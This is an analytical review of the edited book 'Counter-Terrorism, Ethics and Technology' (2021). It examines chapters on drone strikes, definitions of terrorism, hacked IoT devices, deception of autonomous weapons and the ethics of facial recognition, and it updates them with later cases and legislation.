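# "Counter-Terrorism, Ethics and Technology" (2021), edited by Adam Henschke, Alastair Reed, Scott Robbins and Seumas Miller

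## The book and its editors' approach

*Counter-Terrorism, Ethics and Technology* is a collection of twelve essays about the technologies that states use against terrorists and those that terrorists use themselves. Springer published it in December 2021 as an open-access book of 221 pages. Its subjects include armed drones, facial recognition, encrypted messaging, social media and the small networked devices now common in homes and cars. Philosophers wrote much of the book, and they mostly ask what a liberal democracy (a state that holds elections and protects individual rights) may do to stop terrorist attacks without giving up the values it is defending.

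The four editors have different backgrounds. Adam Henschke is an applied ethicist whose earlier books include *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* (2017), on surveillance and personal information, and a co-edited volume on cyberwarfare, according to the Lowy Institute's profile *Adam Henschke*. Seumas Miller is a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia who also holds posts at Delft and Oxford. Alastair Reed, of Swansea University, studies foreign fighters, radicalisation and extremist propaganda, according to his biography on the bookseller IberLibro's site. Scott Robbins, of the University of Bonn, works on the ethics of artificial intelligence in counter-terrorism. His curriculum vitae (Robbins, 2022) lists a chapter on machine learning, mass surveillance and efficacy.

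The book grew out of a European Research Council project on terrorism and collective moral responsibility, which Miller led. Two Australian grants also funded it. Miller held one from the Australian Research Council for work on the ethics and efficacy of intelligence, and Henschke held one from the Australian Department of Defence for work on foreign interference and cyber war. Despite the Defence funding, the book opens with a chapter in which Jessica Wolfendale argues that the drone programme of the United States, Australia's closest ally, is itself a form of terrorism. Miller, Henschke and Jonas Feltes, another contributor, also edited a companion volume, *Counter-Terrorism: The Ethical Issues*, published the same year.

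Henschke is now Research Director and Assistant Professor in philosophy at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Since 2021 he has written a book on cognitive warfare and co-edited another on the ethics of surveillance in emergencies, and his 2026 papers are mostly about enhancing soldiers' abilities. The university also lists a 2024 paper he wrote with John Hardy on a far-right online community. Hardy wrote this book's chapter on the intelligence state. Much of Henschke's work rests on the view, as summarised in the university's announcement of a book launch, that what an intelligence agency may do depends on its purposes, the roles of the people in it and the tools they use.

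### Use, efficacy and justification

Henschke and colleagues begin by complaining that people talk a great deal about cyber-terrorism, though little real activity fits the name. Meanwhile, terrorists fly drones at government forces, recruit on social media and encrypt their messages, and intelligence agencies use machine-learning software to find suspicious behaviour. The editors want a description of how people actually use a technology before anyone judges it.

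They then ask about efficacy, which is how well a technology does the counter-terrorism job an agency uses it for, including its false alarms and misses. For software that tags people as suspicious, they ask how often the tags are correct, how many terrorists the software misses, and how it compares with the previous method. False alarms and misses need separate attention because terrorists are so rare. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 terrorists, and the software tags 99 per cent of them and wrongly tags 1 per cent of everybody else. The software would be 99 per cent accurate overall, but it would tag 99 terrorists and 9,999 innocent people, so only about one tag in a hundred would be right.

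The editors treat efficacy as a key component of any ethical assessment, but say that an effective technology may still be wrong to use. They do not explain how these two claims connect. The obvious connection is proportionality, the requirement that the harm a measure does not be excessive for the good it achieves, and several contributors rely on it. In the invented city, the good is whatever the police can do with 99 correct names, and the harm is whatever happens to the other 9,999 people. If officers only look at a passport photograph a second time, the harm may be acceptable. If they detain everyone on the list, it is hard to see how it could be. Software that caught nobody would fail the test however little harm it did. But even if the good outweighs the harm, the people harmed may have had a right not to be, and improving the software would not settle whether they did.

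The harm a tool does also depends on how it is later used. In the book's abstract, the editors warn of mission creep, the spread of a tool from the exceptional purpose that justified it to ordinary uses. They give the example of China, where they say the need to respond to domestic terrorism is one justification for the "social credit system". Mission creep undermines a judgement of proportionality because that judgement weighed the harm against the prevention of mass murder, and the same camera or database may later be used to catch fare dodgers. But critics need evidence that a particular tool is likely to spread, because the mere possibility would be an objection to almost any police power.

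The editors use the word "ethical" in two senses. The first concerns the content of a question, such as whether the military should use drones at all, whether government surveillance violates privacy, or whether losing encryption would undermine the security of the internet and whether anyone should care. The second concerns how people answer such questions. The editors hold that declaring an action right or wrong is not enough; people must also examine whether their reasons justify the verdict, so a reflexive condemnation of drones would be ethical only in the first sense.

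The editors want liberal democratic values to survive the fight against terrorism, a concern they maintain throughout. They do not define those values in the introduction, but Henschke came closer to defining them in a later interview with the University of Twente, where he named political autonomy, people's ability to decide what happens in their democracy, as the foundation.

### The opening example: Christchurch and Sri Lanka

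The editors begin with a chain of events from 2019. In March, an Australian gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. On Easter Sunday, 21 April, suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in Sri Lanka, most of them in churches and hotels. The editors report that the Sri Lankan defence minister called the bombings a response to Christchurch. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, then lobbied social media companies to do more against terrorism. The editors take this as proof that terrorism is now international and that technology is as much a part of terrorism as it is of the rest of modern life.

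The link between the two attacks was doubtful from the start. Ruwan Wijewardene, who held the junior post of state minister of defence, asserted it, but the Associated Press reported that he gave Parliament no evidence or source. Ardern said she had received no intelligence to support him, according to Newshub's *Sri Lanka doubles down on claim attacks were retaliation for Christchurch massacre* (2019). The terrorism analyst Rita Katz thought the planning had probably begun long before the Christchurch attack.

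Later evidence supports Katz. According to the Sunday Observer's *Initial plan to launch terror attacks in 2020* (2020), a former head of criminal investigations told Sri Lanka's Presidential Commission of Inquiry that the group had first planned to strike in 2020. The International Crisis Group's *After Sri Lanka's Easter Bombings* (2019) reports that the ringleader, the preacher Zahran Hashim, was already urging audiences to support the Islamic State (ISIS) in early 2017. He called for attacks on non-Muslims and the police after anti-Muslim riots in the Kandy district in March 2018. In January 2019, two months before Christchurch, police following leads from an attack on Buddhist statues found 100 kilograms of explosives and weapons at a farm. Investigators later linked the statue attack to Zahran's students. The Crisis Group also reports that the bombers were a rogue offshoot of National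 Thawheed Jamaath, which had expelled Zahran in December 2017. The editors wrongly attribute the bombings to the organisation itself.

Christchurch still mattered to the bombers. *Three Sri Lankan nationals charged in U.S. court with aiding 2019 bombings* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) describes an FBI affidavit in which one suspect said that Zahran had invited him to join a "revenge mission" three days before the bombings, citing both Christchurch and a recent ISIS defeat in Syria. *Zahran's rationale behind Easter attacks revealed* (Ada Derana, 2020) reports that a police officer told the Presidential Commission about a video in which the bombers gave as reasons revenge for Christchurch, insults to Islam and the hope of rallying Sri Lankan Muslims to ISIS. The leader of ISIS, however, praised the bombings as retaliation for the defeat in Syria, the U.S. Department of Justice noted when it announced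 charges. Christchurch may have brought the date forward, but pressure from the police may have done so too, since they were closing in and another suspect thought that Zahran had preferred death to arrest.

The minister's claim therefore doesn't explain why the plot existed, and identifies only one motive among several. Even that could change, because the investigation continues. Newsfirst's *CID Reveals Prison Visits Linked to Pillayan* (2026) covers new witness evidence that detectives presented to a court. The Morning Telegraph reported a state lawyer's submission that, according to one witness, a former intelligence official had organised the bombings for political ends, which remains an allegation.

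The editors write cautiously that Christchurch "is said to have led to" the Sri Lankan attack. Their point about technology companies does not depend on this connection, since the Christchurch gunman livestreamed his killings and published a manifesto online, which was reason enough for Ardern to approach the platforms. The idea that one atrocity set off another across the world is weaker, because Sri Lanka had its own history of mob violence against Muslims. The Crisis Group judged that this violence appears to have fed Zahran's rage.

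### Twelve chapters without a common verdict

The editors arrange the chapters in five parts, mostly by kind of technology.

| Part | Chapters |
| --- | --- |
| Drones | Jessica Wolfendale, "Technology as Terrorism"; Michael Robillard, "On the Moral Significance of Narrative, Imagery, and Social Signalling…"; Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, "Sunlight Glinting on Clouds" |
| Three technologies of terrorism and counter-terrorism | Jonas Feltes, "Weapons of Mass Destruction"; Adam Henschke, "Terrorism and the Internet of Things"; Scott Robbins, "Facial Recognition for Counter-Terrorism" |
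| Surveillance, which extends state power | John Hardy, "The Rise of the Modern Intelligence State"; Michael Clarke, "'No Cracks, no Blind Spots, no Gaps'" |
| Encryption, which limits state power | Seumas Miller and Terry Bossomaier, "Privacy, Encryption and Counter-Terrorism"; Kevin Macnish, "An End to Encryption?" |
| Extremism online | Alastair Reed and Adam Henschke, "Who Should Regulate Extremist Content Online?"; Kosta Lucas and Daniel Baldino, "White Knights, Black Armour, Digital Worlds" |

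Henschke and colleagues claim no consensus among the contributors, which they attribute partly to the state of the debates and partly to their own choice. The drawback is that readers get no shared threshold for how effective a tool must be or how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. Wolfendale, for instance, treats facial recognition as a technology that carries racial bias, while Robbins would let states use it under five conditions. Published reviews that might compare such positions are hard to find.

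For terrorism, Feltes proposes replacing the category "weapons of mass destruction" with a rating of individual weapons. The phrase usually covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but US law also applies it to ordinary bombs, and prosecutors used it against the Boston Marathon bombers. Those four types of weapon account for only 0.233 per cent of the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, and most of those attacks involved targeted poisonings or tear gas.

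Feltes thinks the label itself does harm. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who was preparing ricin, a plant poison, apparently for a bomb. A newspaper ran a headline figure of 13,500 possible deaths, which assumed perfectly pure poison and laboratory conditions. The security official behind the figure expected deaths from the actual device to be in the low hundreds. In London in 2006, officers acting on false intelligence about a chemical or radiological device raided two flats and shot a resident who had no ties to terrorism. Feltes blames the expectation of a catastrophic weapon for the disproportionate force.

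Feltes instead proposes rating each weapon for a particular kind of group in a particular region. Four criteria measure impact: physical damage, "soft" damage such as fear and economic loss, the speed of the attack, and uncertainty about its consequences. Four more concern whether terrorists would choose the weapon: its availability, the expertise it requires, the space it requires, and the advantage the group sees in it. A nuclear bomb rates highest for impact and lowest for availability. This approach meets the editors' demand to look at real use much better than the old label did. But Feltes gives his criteria no scale or weights, so two analysts could rank the same device differently. He himself faults an earlier rating scheme, by William Yengst, for leaving so much to subjective judgement.

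Robillard argues that commanders should consider the stories and images that follow a drone killing when they judge whether it is proportionate. He starts from the military doctrine that a campaign against insurgents depends on the trust of the local population. A strike that kills only its intended targets can still set back the campaign if terrorist groups persuade people that civilians died. He compares a drone strike on a legitimate target, far from any bystander, with a raid on the same target by volunteers who accept a greater risk. The drone strike is better if only deaths count, but the raid may be better once local opinion is considered. Robillard does not think that danger to soldiers makes killing just, because then the army that exposed its troops to the most danger would have the strongest moral case.

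He supports this with interviews that the political scientist Janina Dill conducted with 87 Afghan civilians affected by US combat operations. Seventy of them believed that the coalition had set out to harm them. Robillard notes, however, that they had mostly suffered from air strikes, crossfire, shootings and artillery, not from drones alone. They also distrusted troops on the ground, so there is little reason to expect that a raid would leave a better impression than a drone. Robillard leaves that empirical question to others. He also concedes that effects on opinion are hard to predict or measure, so a commander could cite them in favour of either option.

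## What counts as terrorism: drones, autonomous weapons and hacked devices

Two of the book's chapters define terrorism differently, and some drone strikes would count as terrorism under one definition but not the other. Wolfendale adapts a definition by the philosopher David Rodin. Rodin defines terrorism as "the deliberate, negligent, or reckless use of force against noncombatants" by a state or anyone else, for ideological ends and without a just legal process. For Rodin, an ideological end is a systematic aim for society, as opposed to anger, fear, lust or greed. Henschke starts from the idea that terrorists use physical violence, or a credible threat of it, against some people to change how others behave, usually a government or the wider public. He defines cyber-terrorism as the use of the internet to cause physical violence against non-combatants for a political, religious or ideological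 purpose.

The definitions differ most over intention. Under Rodin's definition, a state that carelessly bombs a wedding in pursuit of an ideological end can commit terrorism without wanting to frighten anyone. Henschke's definition excludes this case because it requires the violence to be a means of influencing someone else.

### Precision and fear

Wolfendale argues that a device makes some choices easier and that the language around it makes those choices look right. She therefore rejects the common assumption that a weapon is morally neutral until somebody uses it well or badly. One American newspaper promised that the electric chair would bring a "less painful and more dignified" death, and botched executions soon followed. Having a device can also become part of the justification for using it. When police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a man who had shot five officers,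 their chief said that they had no choice but to use "all tools necessary".

The precision for which US officials praise drones does not ensure that operators have chosen the right person. In "signature strikes", US forces attack people whose behaviour fits a suspicious pattern, without knowing their names. In February 2010, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, they mistook a convoy for Taliban, partly because some 20 men had gathered at five in the morning. The attack killed 23 people. The men had been travelling together in case a vehicle broke down. In Kabul in August 2021, officials tracked a white Toyota for eight hours, misread what they saw, and launched a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

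Wolfendale thinks the American drone programme would be terrorism even if it hit only known militants, because everyone under the drones lives in fear of them. One Pakistani man told a charity's interviewer that he saw 10 or 15 drones a day and could not sleep. The programme also serves American foreign policy, which she counts as an ideological end.

Her argument has a gap, because she declines to defend Rodin's inclusion of negligent and reckless force on the ground that her cases involve intentional acts. The forces in Uruzgan and Kabul fired intentionally, but at people they thought were militants, so the civilian deaths fit Rodin's definition only if it includes negligent or reckless force. The United States more plausibly inflicts the fear knowingly, since it chooses to keep the drones overhead. But frightening people is not obviously a use of force, and she would have to argue that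 a standing threat of attack is one. She answers the objection that her reasoning would make much of modern war terrorism by accepting that result for wars that blur the line between combatants and civilians. This is consistent, but it means that calling the drone programme terrorism no longer marks it out as unusual.

Her other case is police equipment. Wolfendale reports that the problem of excessive force has not diminished, although manufacturers and police presented tasers as a humane alternative to guns. Prisoners find electric weapons degrading, and torturers have favoured them because they leave few lasting marks. American police use them disproportionately against people of colour, so she sees them, along with tear gas and rubber bullets, as part of a broader system of terrorist control.

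But Rodin defined terrorism as a use of force, not a kind of equipment. An officer who tasers a man to stop him stabbing someone is not using force on a person who should be free from it. Unequal use of tasers is strong evidence of racial bias, but bias can come from prejudice or habit without any systematic aim for society. Wolfendale answers a similar objection about violent protesters by pointing out that police often use riot weapons on peaceful ones. That reply supports calling some police operations terrorism, but it doesn't extend to tasers in general.

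### Can code be violent?

Henschke accepts that cyber-terrorism had not happened when he wrote. ISIS recruited online, guided attackers online and carried out cyber-attacks, but none of these attacks caused physical violence. A message that threatens harm does not qualify either, because the internet only carries the threat. It would be cyber-terrorism if terrorists hijacked driverless cars, drove them at pedestrians and then issued demands.

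Henschke argues against Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013). On his reading, Rid holds that code can act only on other code, so a computer virus, unlike a biological one, cannot attack the body directly. If violence must be physical, which Henschke accepts for the sake of argument, then cyber-attacks are not violent.

Henschke's answer is the Internet of Things (IoT), the networked devices that sense, communicate, process information and act on the physical world. They range from smart televisions to whole systems of driverless cars. Actuators in these devices turn commands in code into physical changes. In a car that unlocks when the owner's phone is near, for example, code moves the lock. Henschke concludes that because code now acts on the physical world, a hacker could use it to injure someone.

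Rid had already allowed for attacks that use hacked devices to cause harm. In *More Attacks, Less Violence* (2013), a reply to his critics, he wrote that code "does not come with its own explosive charge". An attacker who wants to destroy something or hurt someone must therefore use force or energy in the target system. A hijacked car fits this description, since the engine supplies the force. Henschke himself quotes a passage in which Rid says that code can directly affect machines under computer control, and a car door with a remote lock is such a machine. The IoT puts many more of these machines near people, but that does not refute Rid.

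How hard such attacks are to carry out remains in dispute. Rid thought that damaging machinery through software took highly specialised work tailored to each target, and that hacking made sabotage less violent overall. The known cases fit this view fairly well. Henschke describes Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as the only publicly known cyber-attack with physical effects. He overlooks the hackers who opened circuit breakers in Ukraine in December 2015 and blacked out more than 200,000 homes and businesses. But investigators attribute both operations to states, which have far more expertise than most terrorist groups. Henschke needs to show that connected devices make physical attacks feasible for terrorist groups.

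### Five features and an emergent risk

His evidence is a list of five features: the IoT is insecure, in the world, intense, inscrutable and invisible.

The insecurity of internet-connected devices is the easiest problem to document. Manufacturers want the devices to be cheap and easy to connect, so they often ship them with weak protection and a factory password that the buyer never changes. Henschke cites a woman whose former partner used an app to track her car, start and stop it, and control its windows. Because such devices are in the physical world, a hacker can use them to do physical harm. They also reveal where people are. In 2018 an Australian student noticed that a map published by the fitness app Strava showed soldiers' jogging routes, which revealed the layout of military bases. That case shows how familiar devices make people careless, though it involved a leak of information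 and no violence.

Henschke uses "intense" to mean that an attacker could use huge numbers of devices at once. He cites a forecast of more than 41 billion devices by 2027, up from about 8 billion in 2019, but his argument holds with far fewer. In his example, an attacker turns up hundreds of thousands of badly secured heaters during a heatwave, the regional power supply fails, and elderly people die.

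The IoT is inscrutable because AI will have to coordinate so many devices, and people often cannot explain what AI systems do. After an attack, it might be impossible to prove that a system was safe again, so people would stop trusting it. The IoT is also invisible, which leads people to overlook the danger. Its sensors and actuators are tiny, its design choices are hidden from users, and designers cannot foresee every use.

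Henschke calls the combination an "emergent risk", meaning a risk of the whole system that nobody would find by examining each part alone. The heaters illustrate this well, since hacking one would only be a nuisance but hacking half a million would be a disaster. But that example depends only on weak security, physical effects and numbers. Inscrutability and invisibility matter more for noticing an attack and recovering from it. A single hijacked car could also kill people without any emergent risk, so the term applies to only some of the dangers Henschke describes.

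### From "can" to "will"

None of this shows that cyber-terrorism is "not a question of if, but when", as Henschke puts it. He recognises this and offers a separate argument for its likelihood, based on terrorists' need for publicity. He cites the historian Walter Laqueur's view that publicity matters more than the size of an operation, and argues that new methods attract attention because they surprise people. An attack through driverless cars would be new and spectacular, and could frighten people away from the whole technology. The authorities would then have to change their rules, as they did for air travel after the attacks on planes, and those changes would be a kind of success for the terrorists.

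This gives terrorists a motive, but Henschke's own account of ISIS suggests why they might not act on it. In 2014 an ISIS spokesman told followers who had no bomb or bullet to use a rock, a knife or a car. Such attacks need no technical skill and still make the news. A group that wants publicity must also convince people that it was responsible, and the public may mistake an attack that is hard to see and hard to explain for a malfunction. These two of Henschke's five features could therefore make the IoT less attractive to terrorists.

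Henschke admits that he is speculating about publicity. He also expects regulators to keep badly secured driverless cars off the road, and calls an attack with them "hopefully unlikely". His argument supports a warning that terrorists could use these devices and might want to. He gives no probability or date, so events since 2021 cannot disprove the stronger claim that they will.

### Hospitals and AI-assisted intrusions

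In a footnote, Henschke mentions a death in Düsseldorf in 2020 as the first known fatality related to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. According to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, in the *International cyber law: interactive toolkit*, the attack disabled 30 servers at the university hospital. An ambulance carrying a woman with an aortic aneurysm had to go to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, and she died shortly after arriving. The attackers had probably meant to hit the affiliated university, and they handed over the decryption key when police told them they had struck a hospital.

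Prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but decided the attack had not caused the woman's death. Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*, quotes the chief prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, who said that her medical condition was the sole cause and that the delay made no difference. The prosecutors reached this decision more than a year before the book appeared, so Henschke's footnote was already out of date.

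A later case fits his point better. In June 2024 a gang called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025), which also reports that Qilin demanded $50 million. Qilin said the attack was revenge for the British government's conduct in a war, which the gang would not name. BBC's *Don't blame us for people suffering* notes that Qilin had never claimed a political motive before and that experts doubted this one.

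If money was the purpose, this was crime by Henschke's definition. Even sincere revenge might not make it terrorism, because someone who only wants to punish a government is not trying to change what it does. The case also raises a problem with his requirement of violence. He says that the Düsseldorf attack was not terrorism because it lacked a political purpose, which implies that a death from disrupted care would count if the purpose were political. In that case, cyber-terrorism doesn't require actuators, because locking a file can be enough, and it was possible long before smart cars. But if a missing blood test does not count as violence, a group could kill hospital patients for political ends without committing cyber-terrorism. Henschke doesn't choose between these readings.

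The AI-assisted attacks of late 2026 are easier to classify. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports that hackers have used AI agents against organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the agency's term for AI under a presidential order.) The agents speed up attacks, from scouting a network to stealing its data. They quickly modify failed requests and use any login details they find. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the people responsible. On present evidence, these attacks do not meet Henschke's definition, because stealing data is not physical violence and nobody has established a political motive.

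They do affect his forecast. Henschke treats AI as a part of the devices that makes them hard to understand, and does not discuss it as a tool for attackers. If AI agents can do much of the skilled work, Rid's point about rare expertise is somewhat weaker. So far that applies most clearly to breaking in. To injure someone, an attacker must also know how the machine behind the network behaves, although AI may help with that too.

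### Who has to secure the devices

Henschke argues that governments should set and enforce minimum security standards, companies must fix the failings in their products, and users should install updates. Where AI is involved, he wants a way to find the weakness after an attack and to assure the public that someone is dealing with it.

He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who argues that ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. If terrorists hijack a car, anyone who blames its owner must show that the owner should have known of the danger. Designers and producers, however, must themselves justify not having known. This seems fair for a company that chose to give every device the same password. It is less clear what a company owes when someone finds a new flaw in a heater it sold fifteen years ago.

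The law has moved closer to Henschke's position. Since April 2024, British rules have barred companies from selling consumer smart devices with a shared default password and required manufacturers to state how long they will supply security updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is broader. It requires manufacturers to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, with most duties due to apply from December 2027. Both laws place the main burden on manufacturers and ask little of users. However, the European Act excludes cars, the device that Henschke worries about most, because they have their own approval rules.

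### Deceiving autonomous weapons

An enemy can also use a machine for his own purposes without hacking it. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, consider autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. These weapons depend on sensors and image-recognition software, and people can fool both.

Communist soldiers in Vietnam fooled much simpler American sensors. They sent animals past them, left bags of urine beside devices meant to detect people by smell, and played recordings of vehicles, so bombers attacked empty jungle. Modern software has stranger weaknesses. Researchers have altered an image of a turtle so that software labelled it a rifle, though people still saw a turtle. Others put stickers on a stop sign so that software read it as a speed limit sign. A false GPS signal might also send a weapon into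 a building.

Civilians could be harmed by the response to a trick as well as by the trick itself. If soldiers made the heat from their tanks look like the heat from buses, the other side might reprogram its weapons to attack buses. The laws of war permit ruses but forbid combatants to pose as protected people, for instance by putting a red cross on a military vehicle. The Sharkeys suggest that someone could make such a mark visible to a weapon's software but not to the human eye, which would make the offence very hard to detect.

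They also warn that terrorists could trick a state's weapon into hitting a hospital and use the deaths as propaganda. They say it is unclear who would be responsible, although they insist that responsibility for a weapon's behaviour always rests with the people who develop and use it. On Henschke's general definition, the group that tricked the weapon would have committed terrorism if it caused the deaths in order to influence the public, even though the weapon belonged to the state.

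The chapter's title, "Sunlight Glinting on Clouds", refers to an incident in 1983, when Soviet satellites detected sunlight on clouds and a computer identified it as the engines of American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the warnings and correctly reported a false alarm. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that an autonomous weapon could attack before anyone had the chance to doubt such a warning.

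The Sharkeys acknowledge that humans are also easy to deceive, and their examples include the Allied tricks that misled German commanders before D-Day. In Kabul, people were in control and had eight hours, but they still killed ten civilians. Human control therefore protects civilians only if the people in control have time, information from outside the system and a willingness to disbelieve its output. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a target chosen by software is unlikely to detect a deception.

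The Sharkeys call for a treaty banning the development, production and use of all weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The risk of deception is a strong reason to keep such weapons away from places where civilians live, but a weaker reason to ban one that attacks only warships far out at sea. To justify a complete ban, they need their other arguments, especially that software cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage and that letting a machine decide to kill is immoral.

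## When surveillance is justified: facial recognition, prediction and encryption

In *Facial Recognition for Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins opposes a ban on facial recognition technology (FRT), software that compares images of faces. He distinguishes four uses. Verification compares two pictures, such as a traveller's face and a passport photograph. Identification compares one face with a whole database, as the FBI did after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Third, police can check passers-by against a watch list of suspects. Fourth, some companies sell characterisation, which supposedly reads a person's emotions or character from the face. One company, Faception, says it can spot terrorists and professional poker players, a claim Robbins dismisses as pseudo-science.

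Critics who want to ban facial recognition argue that it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, that people who believe they are being watched give up lawful behaviour (the chilling effect), and that a network built to catch terrorists will end up being used to catch jaywalkers (mission creep). Robbins takes these objections seriously. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches, after software wrongly matched him. Robbins could accept such errors if they affected everyone equally, since human witnesses make them too, but they affect people with dark skin more often, which violates equality before the law. On mission creep, he points out that facial recognition removes a limit on ordinary CCTV, where paying staff to search footage for jaywalkers would cost more than the fines would raise.

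He would let a state use FRT on five conditions:

- The state uses it only where people neither have nor should have a reasonable expectation of privacy, such as airports and border crossings.
- It marks the cameras, so that people elsewhere know nobody is identifying them.
- It looks only for serious criminals, such as terrorists.
- It avoids companies that break these rules in building or running their products. Clearview AI, which copied photographs of people from across the internet, is his example.
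- The companies it hires cannot read the data it collects.

Even then, Robbins wants a moratorium until someone shows that the software works and spreads its benefits and harms equally. He suspects that no existing system is good enough, but doesn't say how good a system would have to be.

### The airport, the street and the archive

Robbins's argument relies heavily on the words "should have", which he includes to stop a government from putting cameras on every corner and then claiming that nobody expects privacy there any more. But he explains them only through examples. He says people should have privacy about their comings and goings in their own street but should not expect it at an airport, because officials there already question them and search their bags. The reason he gives for airports only describes what states already do, and he added "should" to rule out reasons of that kind.

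His remarks on CCTV suggest a better criterion, which is whether a camera records the same people often enough to reveal their habits. A street camera with FRT can log each person who passes, and enough entries reveal where someone lives, worships and drinks. Most people cross borders too rarely for border cameras to reveal this, and the state has a reason to check everyone who crosses. By this criterion, a railway station would be treated like a street, since commuters use it every day.

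Robbins imagines that five people are planning an attack in New York and that the best chance of stopping them is to add facial recognition to the city's cameras. He considers requiring a warrant for each suspect, and agrees that this would be a useful power. He still rejects it, because officials stretch the meaning of national security and citizens could never feel sure whom the cameras were looking for. Rejecting it puts lives at serious risk, and his own distinction between uses could reduce that risk. Software that compares each face with five photographs and deletes the rest at once builds no record of anyone's movements. The chilling effect remains, but a city could reduce it by running the search for two days under a judge's order and publishing the details afterwards.

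The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this course. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using live FRT in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to find suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. A court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police may start first and apply within 24 hours. The Act also bans the indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, which resembles the rule Robbins proposes about contractors. But it exempts systems used solely for national security, so it might not cover an intelligence agency pursuing the same plotters. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the civil liberties group Statewatch advises Britain not to copy the Act, whose safeguards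 it considers vague and often easy to circumvent.

Robbins's five conditions fit old footage badly because he wrote them for cameras. Suppose a recording shows a man planting a bomb. Police might compare his face from one frame with photographs of people they have arrested before, or they might scan every face in a month of recordings from across the city to find out where he had been. The city-wide search would harm bystanders in the footage far more than the one-frame search, which would barely affect them. If the rule about places covers recordings, it would forbid both searches, yet Robbins does not object to the FBI's identification of people who stormed the Capitol. The AI Act handles this better because it exempts the first identification of a suspect from court approval and forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime.

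Searches of stored images also led to Williams's arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant.

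### How often a match is right

Robbins cites work by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru as evidence of bias, giving error rates of 34 per cent for African women and 0.8 per cent for white men. Their 2018 study, *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that labels a face male or female, not software that identifies people. The higher figure is the worst product's error rate for darker-skinned women. The US standards institute, NIST, lists research on gender estimation separately from research on face recognition.

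Robbins is nevertheless right that recognition software can be biased. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that bad photographs cause many missed matches, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, sometimes because developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups.

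Even unbiased software could produce mostly false alarms at airports, for the same reason as in the invented city of a million people. Suppose 50 of a country's 50 million air travellers in a year were wanted terrorists. Software that recognised 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 45 terrorists and about 50,000 innocent people, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be right.

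Police now report far fewer false alarms. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the Metropolitan Police's false alarm rate as 0.0003 per cent of more than three million faces. At that rate, the imaginary airports would flag about 150 innocent people, and nearly one alert in four would be right. Officers could easily recheck 150 passports. But the rate might rise with a longer watch list, because each passer-by would be more likely to resemble somebody on it.

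Results also depend on how many wanted people walk past. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts in a year. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At the Metropolitan Police's rate, that many faces would produce about one false alert, so the software was not unusually prone to false alarms. Because these figures do not count misses, nobody knows whether the software missed wanted people or hardly any came by.

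Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people. The BBC reports that the force called the imbalance statistically insignificant. Ten cases are few, but even if half the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about one time in 18. Black people make up about 13.5 per cent of London's population, though more in some areas where police use the cameras. A watch list with many Black people on it could also produce the imbalance without any fault in the software.

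The bias was clearer in searches of stored photographs. In tests published in December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that at one setting the police's software gave false matches in 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people and 0.04 per cent for white people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces a replacement, available from 2027, that the department describes as highly accurate and free of bias. Whether that would end the moratorium depends on what Robbins means by equal, since error rates may never be identical for every group but could become very low for all of them.

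### From wanted criminals to immigration

British police routinely break the rule about places. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of rape suspects. The Home Office also cites a 10.5 per cent fall in crime there, but without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much the cameras contributed. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used FRT to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. Most of the others had apparently done nothing wrong that day, so police were monitoring known offenders as well as searching for wanted ones.

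Big Brother Watch (2025) disputes that the London cameras mainly find serious wanted criminals. The Home Office now also has a policy for using live FRT in administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Ministers defend the technology by pointing to rapists, but this policy extends its use to people who may have committed no crime. This is not a pure case of mission creep from counter-terrorism, because British police did not adopt FRT only for terrorism.

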